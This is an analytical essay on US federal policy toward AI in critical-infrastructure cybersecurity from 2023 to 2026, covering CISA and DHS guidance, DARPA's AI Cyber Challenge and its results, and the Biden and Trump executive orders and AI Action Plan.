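The Department of Homeland Security published guidelines for infrastructure operators on April 29, 2024, as Executive Order 14110 required. DHS (2024) credited CISA with leading the work. CISA had analyzed the risk assessments that the agencies responsible for each sector completed that January, and sorted the risks into three categories. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* lists these as attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI's design and implementation.

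The DHS guidelines were clearer than the roadmap, where line of effort 3 had mixed the first two categories. They also addressed the objection about speed and scale. According to IBM's *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, attacks using AI include those in which AI is used to "automate, enhance, plan, or scale" a physical attack or a cyberattack.

The guidelines were still a catalog of risks, and they cannot show whether AI favors attackers because they leave out most of what defenders gain. Their advice followed NIST's general method for managing AI risk, which SC Media summarizes as "govern, map, measure, manage".

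JCDC.AI prepared for security incidents involving AI. On June 13, 2024, according to its web page *Artificial Intelligence*, CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on such incidents, in which participants talked through their response to an imaginary emergency. CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook by late 2024 and published it in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies and the government can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems. Like much of what CISA did under the roadmap, it is mainly about protecting AI.

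### The archived plan and the shrinking agency

In 2025 CISA stamped "ARCHIVE" on the roadmap. This does not necessarily mean that the agency had changed its mind, because the plan covered only 2023 and 2024 and Trump had revoked the order behind much of it. In September 2025 CISA still promised on its AI web page to implement the roadmap.

By then CISA had far fewer people to do this work. In April 2023 Easterly had told Congress that the workforce had grown by nearly 1,000 in a couple of years. Two years later, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported a plan to remove about 1,300 employees and contractors. Its sources expected significant cuts at the National Risk Management Center, which analyzes risks to infrastructure. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reported that nearly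 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had quit or lost their jobs by August 2026. These losses roughly canceled the growth Easterly had described.

Temple-Raston and Smalley report that the White House believed CISA had helped suppress conservative views, and that conservatives objected to how the agency had handled election interference and misinformation. These complaints were not about AI, so the cuts are not evidence that the administration thought defenders were winning or needed less help.

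Critics argue that cuts to CISA's workforce weakened the country's defenses at the wrong time. In August 2026, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to study the effects. They wrote that CISA had lost staff just as adversaries were "accelerating attacks against critical infrastructure" (Greig). They also complained that Congress did not know enough about the changes (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*).

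The critics' case is plausible, but nobody had yet measured the damage. David Stern's departure shows what the agency could lose. He had been the driving force behind a program that warns organizations about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Easterly told Congress in 2023 that CISA could sometimes alert a school or college after criminals had planted the software but before they activated it. Such warnings depend on tips from researchers and companies, and on staff who can pass them on quickly. If AI shortens the time between break-in and damage, warnings become more valuable but harder to deliver in time.

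CISA kept its power to give orders to civilian agencies and issued new directives in 2026. It also began to rebuild its staff. Nick Andersen, the acting director, planned to hire about 300 people, and about 250 candidates were awaiting clearance by September 2026, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Andersen gave priority to operational teams and regional staff. But Trump's budget proposal for 2027 would cut another $700 million, nearly a quarter of what CISA received in 2023. That could require 900 more layoffs, three times the number of planned hires, according to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026).

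## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2026

In March 2025 DARPA (2025) wrote that it was working toward a future in which software vulnerabilities "are patched nearly as quickly as they're found". It pursued this goal through the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize contest that ran from August 2023 to August 2025. Contestants built cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find vulnerabilities and write patches without human help.

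DARPA focused on open-source software, which anyone can read, use and change. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, said in SIGNAL Media's *AI Cyber Challenge Prepares for Final Battle* that more than 80% of critical infrastructure applications contain it. Volunteers write much of this code, and in some cases one person maintains a highly critical project as a side job. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office in charge, argued in Darktrace's *'A world where software vulnerabilities are the exception'* that finding flaws "isn't enough" unless defenders can also fix them at scale.

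In DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the agency's director, Stephen Winchell, said that adversaries were using AI to "amplify their exploits" and that the contest's systems would give defenders "a much-needed edge". In this view, AI can help defenders more than attackers, at least if the government pays for the right tools.

### The 2016 precedent and the change of president

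DARPA had run a similar contest before, the Cyber Grand Challenge, to speed up the development of systems that could defend against cyberattacks "as fast as they are launched", according to DARPA's *CGC*. In the final on August 4, 2016, seven machines attacked one another's software while repairing their own. A Pittsburgh team won $2 million with its machine, Mayhem. DARPA spent $55 million on the whole effort, according to Reuters' *Geeks win millions for teaching computers to battle each other* (2016).

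The machines worked on small programs written for the contest. These ran on a special system that DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Portal Info* called "incompatible with any other software in the world", so the result was weak evidence of how the machines would handle ordinary software. The program's manager, Mike Walker, was still confident that it would hasten the day when attackers lost "the inherent advantage they enjoy today", Military Embedded Systems reported. Seven years later, DARPA was still looking for a way to end that advantage.

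The Biden administration announced the new contest on August 9, 2023, almost three months before Executive Order 14110. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America’s Critical Software* (2023) promised almost $20 million in prizes and help from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2024 the health department's research agency, ARPA-H, joined as a partner and committed $20 million to prizes and getting the technology into use. The prize total rose to $29.5 million: $7 million to help small businesses enter, $2 million for each of the seven semifinal winners, and $8.5 million shared by the top three teams in the final.

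Trump had been president for more than six months and had revoked Biden's AI order by the time of the final, but the contest went ahead. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* describes Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, joining the winners on stage. DARPA and ARPA-H also added $1.4 million for teams that put their systems to work on real software. Letting an inherited contest finish is weak evidence of what an administration believes, but the extra money is stronger evidence because it was a new decision.

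### Planted flaws and points for patches

The organizers copied real open-source projects and planted flaws in the copies. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the final, based on the organizers' data and the contestants' code. Its authors include the leader of the winning team, so they are not neutral. They report that the organizers modeled most of the planted flaws on old vulnerabilities but wrote them from scratch, so that no language model could have memorized the answers.

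Some of the flaws were not very realistic. For example, the organizers added support for an invented protocol called "totallyfineprotocl" to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and put an error inside it. Curl's maintainer calls the error "rather crude" in *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025).

Some challenges required a system to search a whole project, while others required it to check a recent change to the code, as a maintainer would before accepting a contribution. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

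A team earned up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed, by submitting an input that made the program crash or misbehave, and up to 6 points for a working patch. It could also earn 1 point for correctly judging whether a bug report was valid. It earned up to 7 more points for linking a proof, a patch and a report on the same flaw, but lost points for a wrong link.

Points for proofs and patches fell steadily to half their value by the deadline:

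score = full value × (0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × time allowed))

A patch submitted three hours into a six-hour challenge therefore earned 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. The organizers multiplied a team's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, and one with 50% accuracy lost only about 6%. The organizers wanted to encourage experiments, but a volunteer maintainer would probably be less tolerant of receiving one bad patch for every good one.

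### How one system found, proved and repaired a flaw

Buttercup, a system built by the New York security company Trail of Bits, came second. To illustrate its method, suppose a program that reads image files sets aside 64 bytes of memory for an image's title but never checks the title's length.

To find the flaw, Buttercup relies on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs until something goes wrong. Random data rarely looks enough like an image for the program to read it, so Buttercup has a language model study the code and write short scripts that produce plausible image files. The fuzzer then alters these files repeatedly. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) explains that starting with such files helps the fuzzer reach more of the code and trigger particular kinds of flaw.

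Eventually one file has an 80-byte title, and the program writes past the end of the space it set aside. A checking tool built into the test version stops the program and reports where the error happened. Buttercup groups the inputs that cause the same crash and submits one as proof. This input breaks the program but doesn't give anyone control of it, so it is not yet an exploit.

Buttercup divides the repair among several AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through a task in steps. One works out the cause of the crash, and others gather the relevant code, choose a strategy and write the patch. In this example, the patch might reject any title longer than 64 bytes. Buttercup then rebuilds the program, tries the crashing inputs again and runs the project's own tests. If a check fails, another agent analyzes the failure and the system tries again. If everything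 passes, Buttercup submits the patch and links it to the proof.

Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones would suffice if its engineers broke the work into small enough steps. According to Trail of Bits (2025), its system, Buttercup, found 28 vulnerabilities in the final and patched 19.

### The results, and which percentages to use

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
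|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The published rates of flaws found and patched in the final differ because DARPA changed its count of the planted flaws. At the award ceremony, Carney used a count of 70 (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*), so the 54 flaws found and 43 patched came to 77% and 61%. The contest's administrator later corrected the count to 63, which gives 86% and 68%. Both sets of figures still circulate, and DARPA used 70 again in a podcast that September.

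DARPA's corrected announcement also misstates the patch rate as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". The teams patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 they identified. The 68% figure happens to be correct for the semifinal, where teams patched 15 of the 22 flaws they found.

Data from Zhang and colleagues support the count of 43. They gave two simple AI patching tools the proofs for all 63 flaws, and together the tools patched 36. The contest systems patched all but nine of those 36, plus 16 others, for a total of 43.

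Teams found 86% of the planted flaws in the final, up from 37% in the semifinal, but better AI explains only part of the rise. Each team had four hours and $100 per challenge in the semifinal, compared with six or twelve hours and an average budget of about $2,500 per challenge in the final. The planted flaws were also different.

DARPA's 45-minute figure probably does not count from the start of a challenge. Zhang and colleagues find that the average patch arrived 24% of the way through the time allowed, or about 86 minutes into a six-hour challenge. DARPA may have measured something narrower, such as the time between proving a vulnerability and patching it.

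The $152 cost is also easy to misread. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* gives it as the average cost to find and patch a vulnerability, but Carney's slides define it as the cost of one success of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, a judgment on a bug report or a set of linked submissions. The teams spent $359,000 in all, enough for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. Many of these must have been repeats, and one system generated more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and patched 19 flaws, or about $2,100 per flaw. That is still cheap compared with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

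### What separated the teams

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 393 points to Trail of Bits' 219. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this lead to reliability. Team Atlanta's system kept working through all seven phases of the final, while Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stopped partway. Theori lost 16 points for inaccurate submissions and finished third, less than 9 points behind Trail of Bits.

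Of the 63 planted flaws, 34 were easy enough for ordinary fuzzing to find without a language model. The organizers had chosen some of these 34 to test patching rather than finding. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have placed in the top three.

AI made its clearest difference on 22 flaws that the contest systems found and ordinary fuzzing did not. Some could be reached only with a valid PDF or spreadsheet, or with text in a particular encoding. A language model could read the code, work out what input the program required and build it, whereas the random changes used in fuzzing would almost never produce a suitable input.

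Correct patches were harder to produce. Zhang and colleagues had experts read the patches from the two simple tools, and the experts found that 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's were wrong, although all had passed every automatic check. Some of the wrong patches stopped the crash but left the underlying error in place, and others changed what the program did. The contest systems mostly did better, but wrong patches remained common. This weakens the case for automation, because an expert still has to read each patch, and DARPA wanted automation to make up for a shortage of expert time.

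### What maintainers did with the real flaws

The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these and 11 patches, all for Java programs. In later counts, Zhang and colleagues list 25 such flaws, 12 of them patched, and Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that engineers reproduced 27. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which handled the reports to maintainers.

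The engineers checked every finding before reporting it, because open-source maintainers were already receiving many worthless AI-written reports. Even so, some findings did not count as security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect any kind of error when processing a file, so they don't promise to prevent such errors. Fourteen of the 15 Java flaws that Zhang and colleagues list made a program run out of memory or stack space. Such flaws may let an attacker crash a service but don't usually give the attacker access to it.

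Maintainers had fixed some of the other flaws before the reports arrived. A Google-run fuzzing service had already found one that the project had not yet fixed, so better detection would not have helped with that flaw.

After the final, teams could earn up to $200,000 each from the extra $1.4 million by finding and fixing flaws in important software. When this phase ended in March 2026, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid out $830,000. Carney told OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation that advised the contest, that some maintainers had committed fixes nearly identical to the ones the teams suggested.

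Several teams continued on their own. The fourth-placed team reports on its FuzzingBrain page that it found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. That is a good rate for unsolicited reports, though more than a third were still unpatched.

Jeff Diecks, writing on the same blog as Woeste, says maintainers should be careful with AI-generated patches. Researchers from the contest reviewed 630 of them and found that 20 to 40% were wrong despite passing all automatic tests. Choosing the most promising patch from several systems reduced the problem but did not remove it.

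Curl's maintainer wrote on daniel.haxx.se in 2026 that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all involving AI. The reports often contained good proofs, which used to be difficult to produce and now took "a prompt or two". But AI was still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, so he had to do that sorting himself.

Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take up the tools. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators did not see how the systems would fit their equipment, some trusted their own staff, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with the health department, in a project that fixed many flaws in medical devices. Biden's cybersecurity order of January 2025 had also scheduled a pilot in the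 energy sector to follow the contest.

### Whether the contest shows that AI favors defenders

The contest showed that AI can find and patch many flaws quickly and cheaply. That is not enough to support Winchell's claim about an edge for defenders, because an edge also depends on what attackers can do with similar technology. The 2016 machines attacked one another, but in the AI Cyber Challenge no team carried out attacks or had to turn a flaw into an exploit.

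Michael Brown of Trail of Bits told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this was fortunate for the contestants. His company's research for the UK's AI Security Institute had found that language models were good at writing patches but much worse at writing exploits. A lasting gap would have given defenders an advantage and supported DARPA's view better than anything measured in the contest, but the finding applied to the models of mid-2025. By spring 2026, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public.

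DARPA also measured time only until a patch was written. Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, which helped pay for the contest, said that health care organizations take 491 days on average to patch their software. Where most of that time goes into testing and installation, as in the earlier exposure example, writing the patch in 45 minutes barely shortens the delay.

One good reply to this is that maintainers can catch flaws before releasing the software, which spares every user from installing a patch later. Nearly half of the planted flaws, 30 of 63, were in recent changes to the code. Catching flaws before release works well for new code but does nothing for old flaws in equipment already in use. The other good reply is that AI may speed up installation as well. Infrastructure operators often struggle to test patches on customized machines, and Carney told Cybersecurity Dive that his conversations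 with them centered on the systems' ability to check that a patch works. The contest did not test whether this ability shortens the wait before a patch is installed.

The most serious objection is that attackers can use the tools too. To accept prizes, teams had to publish their systems as open-source software, and all seven finalists did. Anyone can download these systems, so an attacker can run the part that finds and proves flaws and ignore the part that repairs them. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that the same tools offer "a potential advantage for attackers if they get access to the same data".

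Carney rejected this objection in his interview with SIGNAL Media. He cited a study of nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, of which the most active ransomware groups had exploited only four. Attackers already have more flaws than they use, he argued, so "the availability of vulnerabilities is not the limiting factor". Defenders have more to gain from automation because analyzing and patching their software takes a great deal of effort.

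This argument is reasonable for ransomware groups in 2024. But by the same figures, patching most of those 1,000 flaws probably would not have stopped the groups either, since they needed only four. And if attackers used so few flaws because exploits took skilled labor to write, AI that writes exploits would remove that limit. Spies may also value a flaw nobody else knows about much more than criminals do.

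Zhang and colleagues offer a different defense, that the systems repair flaws as well as find them, which lets defenders act before attackers do. This is true only if defenders run the systems first. The release probably gave skilled attackers little they could not have built themselves, since the finalists relied mostly on commercial models and known techniques. But DARPA gave both sides the tools at the same time, so defenders could gain an advantage only by using them sooner and more widely than attackers. By March 2026, open-source projects had begun to do so, but most infrastructure operators had not.

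## The cybersecurity order Biden signed and Trump amended, 2025

In January 2025 President Biden ordered a pilot project that might have tested whether AI could help a power company install patches on its own equipment, which DARPA's contest did not test. The pilot was to start within six months of the contest's end. President Trump removed it from the order that June, two months before the contest's final, but kept Biden's statement about what AI could do for defenders. Because Trump edited Biden's order instead of replacing it, readers can compare the two administrations' positions almost word by word.

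### The national security memorandum of October 2024

Three months before that order, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, which Executive Order 14110 had required. Most of it concerns how military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI and how the country can keep its lead in the technology. In its cyber provisions, which concentrated on attack, Biden ordered two agencies to find out how much AI models could help attackers.

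The US AI Safety Institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would cover a model's ability to aid offensive cyber operations, along with dangers such as biological weapons. The institute would tell the developers and the president's national security adviser about any risks it found.

The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of models' capacity to "detect, generate, and/or exacerbate offensive cyber threats". These tests had to measure how far misused AI could speed up attacks. The word "detect" is almost the only sign in the public text that the same models might help defenders. Other provisions called for guidance on protecting AI systems themselves. A classified annex covers "countering adversary use of AI", so Biden may have ordered more defensive work than the public text shows.

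The memorandum implies that AI might help attackers a great deal, but not that it would help them more than defenders. The NSA's tests would cover only attack, and CISA's pilot had covered only defense, so neither could show which side gained more.

### What Biden ordered in January 2025

Biden signed Executive Order 14144 on January 16, 2025, four days before he left office. Its AI section opens by saying that AI "has the potential to transform cyber defense by rapidly identifying new vulnerabilities", detecting threats on a larger scale, and automating defense (Federal Register, 2025). It then says the government "must accelerate the development and deployment of AI", look for ways to protect critical infrastructure with it, and speed up research.

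The section does not mention attackers who use AI. Read alone, it might suggest that the Biden administration did not fear AI in cybersecurity, although NSM-25 might suggest that it did. The two texts had different purposes, and together they suggest that officials expected AI to have large effects on both attack and defense. The word "potential" is also cautious, since a technology can have the potential to transform defense and still help attackers more.

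The energy pilot was the most concrete of Biden's measures. The Energy Department, working with DARPA and Homeland Security, had to launch it within 180 days of the end of the AI Cyber Challenge, which would have meant about February 2026. The department would involve private infrastructure companies where appropriate and assess the results. The pilot could cover finding vulnerabilities, "automatic patch management" and spotting malicious activity, both on ordinary office systems and on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

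The timing suggests that Biden's advisers expected the contest to produce tools worth trying on the power grid. Patch management was also the right thing to try, since delays in installing patches often expose systems more than delays in writing them do. But the order says only that the pilot "may include" patch management, so the department could have left it out.

Biden gave the Defense Department 270 days to set up "a program to use advanced AI models for cyber defense". The instruction includes little else and doesn't specify which systems to protect or how to judge success.

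Four science agencies, including NIST and the National Science Foundation, had 150 days to prioritize funding for large labeled datasets for cyber defense research. The labels might mark which network traffic came from an intruder, so that researchers can train and test software to recognize it. The agencies also had to open their existing datasets to academic researchers as far as security and business confidentiality allowed.

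The same agencies had to give priority to research on four topics:

- ways for people and AI to work together on defensive analysis
- the security of AI coding assistants and the code they produce
- methods for designing secure AI systems
- prevention of, and recovery from, cyber incidents involving AI systems

Only the research on defensive analysis was clearly about using AI to defend computers. The rest was wholly or partly about making AI itself safer to use.

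Biden's last measure applied the 2023 argument by CISA's Lai and Spring that AI is a kind of software. It gave the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence 150 days to start handling vulnerabilities in AI software through their existing procedures for other vulnerabilities.

### What Trump kept, struck and added

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, but he only edited individual lines of Executive Order 14144, as the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) explains. He made these amendments in the White House's *Executive Order 14306* (2025), which he signed on June 6.

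| Subject | Biden's AI section | Trump's AI section |
|---|---|---|
| AI's potential to transform cyber defense | Opening sentence | Same sentence without the word "new" |
| Government's duty to accelerate AI | Second sentence | Nothing |
| Energy pilot | Launch within 180 days of the end of DARPA's contest | Nothing |
| Defense Department program | Due October 13, 2025 | Nothing |
| Funding for new datasets | Due June 15, 2025 | Nothing |
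| Access to existing datasets | Due June 15, 2025 | Same task, due November 1, 2025 |
| Four research topics | Due June 15, 2025 | Nothing |
| Vulnerabilities in AI software | Due June 15, 2025 | Same task, due November 1, 2025, with two more White House offices involved |

Trump's amendments left the claim about AI's defensive potential almost intact. Biden had written that AI could rapidly identify "new vulnerabilities", and Trump cut the word "new". His drafters also removed "novel" from a passage on CISA's search for threats in federal networks. In *Trump 47's First Cybersecurity Executive Order*, a clause-by-clause analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Leiserson (2025) interprets that deletion as letting CISA hunt for familiar threats too. Cutting "new", if it was meant to change anything, probably widens the claim about AI in the same way, to cover old flaws as well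 as new ones.

Nothing replaced the pilot, the Defense program, the dataset funding or the research topics. Biden's order already contained the requirement to open existing datasets, in nearly the same words, although IT Brew (2025) reported that Trump "inserted" it. Trump's only real addition to the AI section was to have two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, help coordinate work on AI vulnerabilities.

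After the edit, nothing in the AI section required any agency to use AI for defense. The two remaining tasks were modest: opening datasets, which might help researchers build better defensive tools, and managing vulnerabilities in AI software, which protects AI from attack. The section kept its hopeful opening sentence, but officials could justify both tasks whether they believed AI helped attackers or defenders more.

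Elsewhere in the order, Trump kept an instruction for NIST to publish guidance on how to "securely and reliably deploy patches and updates", which also matters for the balance between attackers and defenders. Leiserson traces interest in this subject to July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Organizations test patches before installing them partly because they fear such accidents.

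Trump also removed a requirement that companies selling software to the government send CISA evidence of secure development practices, which CISA would then check. Cybersecurity Dive called this a significant reversal of policy. The removal may affect the balance between attackers and defenders more than anything in the AI section, since attackers can't exploit flaws that never reach customers, with or without AI. Leiserson was less worried, because Trump left in place Biden's 2021 order under which software makers vouch for their own practices. But Biden had tried to add checks because some suppliers vouched for their practices and still left well-known vulnerabilities unfixed.

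### The White House's reasons

*President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025), a fact sheet the White House published with Trump's order, gave one reason specific to AI, which was that the order refocused AI work "towards identifying and managing vulnerabilities, rather than censorship". This does not fit the text, because Biden's AI section contained nothing about speech or censorship, and the energy pilot that Trump removed could have included finding vulnerabilities.

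The fact sheet contains a more general and more convincing complaint, that the Biden administration was "micromanaging technical cybersecurity decisions better handled at the department and agency level", where officials could weigh costs and find their own solutions. That describes the AI cuts reasonably well, and many of the other cuts too. Trump also removed detailed instructions on email encryption, login security and quantum-resistant encryption. Leiserson found that Trump's order consistently reduced the number of specific demands from the White House.

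Still, dislike of micromanagement cannot fully explain why Trump dropped the pilot on defending the energy sector. He kept another pilot, in which agencies would publish cybersecurity rules in a form computers can read, and gave it a one-year deadline that Biden had not set. He also set exact dates for several of NIST's tasks. His administration was therefore willing to order a pilot from the White House when it liked the project.

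The administration probably also had budget reasons for removing the research priorities. Leiserson notes that the removal matched its budget request, which proposed a 22% cut for NIST. A government that plans to spend less on research has a reason to delete research instructions even if it thinks the research would succeed.

It is also unclear how carefully anyone weighed individual clauses, so the deletions may not all reflect considered judgments about AI. CyberScoop's *The overlooked changes that two Trump executive orders could bring to cybersecurity* (2025) reports that several sources did not know who had written the order. One said some agency staff had complained that other agencies had too little chance to review it, and another said the National Security Council's director for cyber appeared to have had no role.

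### Whether the administrations disagreed about AI

The evidence suggests that the two administrations agreed on what AI could do for defenders but disagreed about how much the White House should direct. Trump's drafters removed only one word from the opening sentence, though they could easily have cut all of it. They did cut the next sentence, which was about what the government must do rather than AI's abilities. They also left DARPA's contest alone. Extra prize money followed two months later, which would be an odd decision for an administration that had lost faith in AI-based defense.

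On this view, Trump changed how the policy would be carried out. Biden wanted federal departments to try out AI defenses and fund the research behind them, while Trump expected more from companies and from agencies acting on their own judgment. The Congressional Research Service similarly describes the wider order as reducing federal agencies' role in shaping the country's cybersecurity and giving the private sector more influence. It also lists "limiting agency AI work" to cybersecurity automation among the changes, but that goes too far, because Trump withdrew instructions and did not forbid anything. The Energy Department remained free to run the same pilot.

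Critics argued that Trump's order, together with cuts to staff and budgets, weakened the country's defenses. Representative Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the House cybersecurity subcommittee, told CyberScoop that even if Trump's goals for cybersecurity and AI were sincere, "he's gutted the staff needed to meet them". Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, saw a contradiction in giving NIST more work while proposing to cut its budget by about a fifth. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology compared the order to removing guardrails from bridges in the name of safer roads, though she was talking mainly about identity checks and general security rules.

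There is a stronger case for keeping the energy pilot than these general complaints. A government trial in working energy companies could have shown whether operators were right to doubt that the contest's tools would fit their equipment. Private companies have less reason to pay for such a trial, since their competitors would also benefit from the results.

On the other hand, nobody knows whether Congress would have funded the pilot or whether it would have worked well, and CISA's earlier pilot had found only modest gains. The loss to defense is also hard to measure because so little had begun. Trump signed his amendments nine days before the earliest deadline in the AI section, and the Congressional Research Service reports that many of the efforts in Biden's order never started. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told CyberScoop that it was hard to say an effort was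 going the wrong way when it had not started.

The deletions probably deprived the government of some useful knowledge about AI in critical infrastructure, and possibly of a Defense program that the Pentagon could have created anyway.

### What agencies had done by late 2026

There is little public evidence about the two surviving AI tasks. NIST (2025) listed opening datasets among its responsibilities but did not report that it had finished, and it last updated the list in July 2025, more than three months before the November 1 deadline. That deadline fell during a government shutdown. NIST moved faster on patches, publishing draft guidance for comment by July. A CISA spokeswoman told CyberScoop that the agency had taken "decisive action" since Trump took office, strengthened by the June order, but she did not mention AI in her statement.

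NSM-25 outlasted the order that had called for it by more than sixteen months. Federal testers went on to examine frontier models' hacking abilities. Trump replaced the memorandum on June 5, 2026, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justified the change by saying that NSM-25 had imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. Neither reason concerns whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

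The new memorandum's public text does not order tests of how much AI models could speed up cyberattacks. Its security provisions are meant to keep the government's AI systems reliable and help companies protect theirs from theft and tampering. Executive Order 14409, signed three days earlier, relied on classified tests of models' cyber abilities, so the omission does not show that the White House had stopped worrying about AI-enabled attacks.

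That order also restored some of the federal direction that Trump had removed a year earlier. It required the Defense Department to "prioritize the cyber defense" of its information systems within 30 days, Lawfare reports. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes a clearinghouse through which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA would work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and confirm vulnerabilities and distribute patches. Participation would be voluntary, but the three agencies now had orders to help operators find and patch flaws, including some of the work that the energy pilot might have tried.

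## The AI Action Plan, July 2025

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, less than seven weeks after President Trump cut the energy pilot from Biden's order. The plan depended on power companies, hospitals and other infrastructure operators adopting AI defenses. Its authors were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. CSET reports that they adopted many suggestions from more than 10,000 public comments.

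Most of the plan is about innovation, data centers and competition with China. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations, and CSET describes the main ones as proposals, limited to what federal agencies can do. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed three executive orders to put some of it into effect. They dealt with permits for data centers, exports of American AI and perceived ideological bias in language models, and none was specifically about the plan's recommendations on infrastructure cybersecurity.

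### The argument about infrastructure

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the full text of the plan. The main cyber passage is a single paragraph, which begins by saying that as AI gets better at writing software, its usefulness for "both cyber offense and defense will expand". Biden's order of January 2025 and Trump's edited version of it had mentioned only the gain for defense. The new sentence does not compare the two gains.

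The AI Action Plan says that owners of critical infrastructure especially need strong defenses, and that many of them "operate with limited financial resources". It says AI systems "can be excellent defensive tools", and that with "continued adoption" of such tools, operators "can stay ahead of emerging threats".

The White House's AI Action Plan says defenders can "stay" ahead if they adopt AI, which implies that they are already ahead. Specialists have long thought that attackers start with the advantage, and the plan offers no evidence against that view.

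The AI Action Plan also warned that an operator that installs AI gives attackers a new target. It therefore called for AI in safety-critical uses to be secure by design and able to detect a drop in its own performance or signs of an attack. This is sensible advice, but it adds to the cost of the AI tools that the plan had just recommended to infrastructure owners with little money.

### How much depends on adoption

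Presumably the drafters hoped that automated tools would replace some of the experts whom small operators cannot afford. The Obama White House had hoped for the same thing in 2016. But someone still has to buy the tools, install them and check their work. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* (2025) objected that the plan proposed no new spending for this and did not explain how poorer utilities would pay. It added that the tools of the time needed a lot of human expertise and direction to work, which fits what CISA's analysts had found in their pilot.

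The plan itself gives reason to doubt that adoption will be rapid. In a separate passage on the economy, it called "limited and slow adoption" the main obstacle to AI's benefits and described critical sectors such as health care as "especially slow to adopt". It attributed this to distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards. Its remedies included places where companies could test AI under regulators' supervision, and NIST-led efforts to develop standards in fields such as health care and energy. These might speed up adoption in general, but the plan asked NIST to measure productivity, and using AI for tasks such as writing letters does not make a hospital more secure.

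An example with invented numbers shows why adoption of AI defenses matters. Suppose 1,000 water utilities suffer a total of 100 break-ins a year. Attackers start using AI, which doubles that number, and an AI defense tool stops 80% of break-ins at any utility that runs it.

| Utilities with the tool | Break-ins at those utilities | Break-ins at the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
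| 250 | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| 625 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

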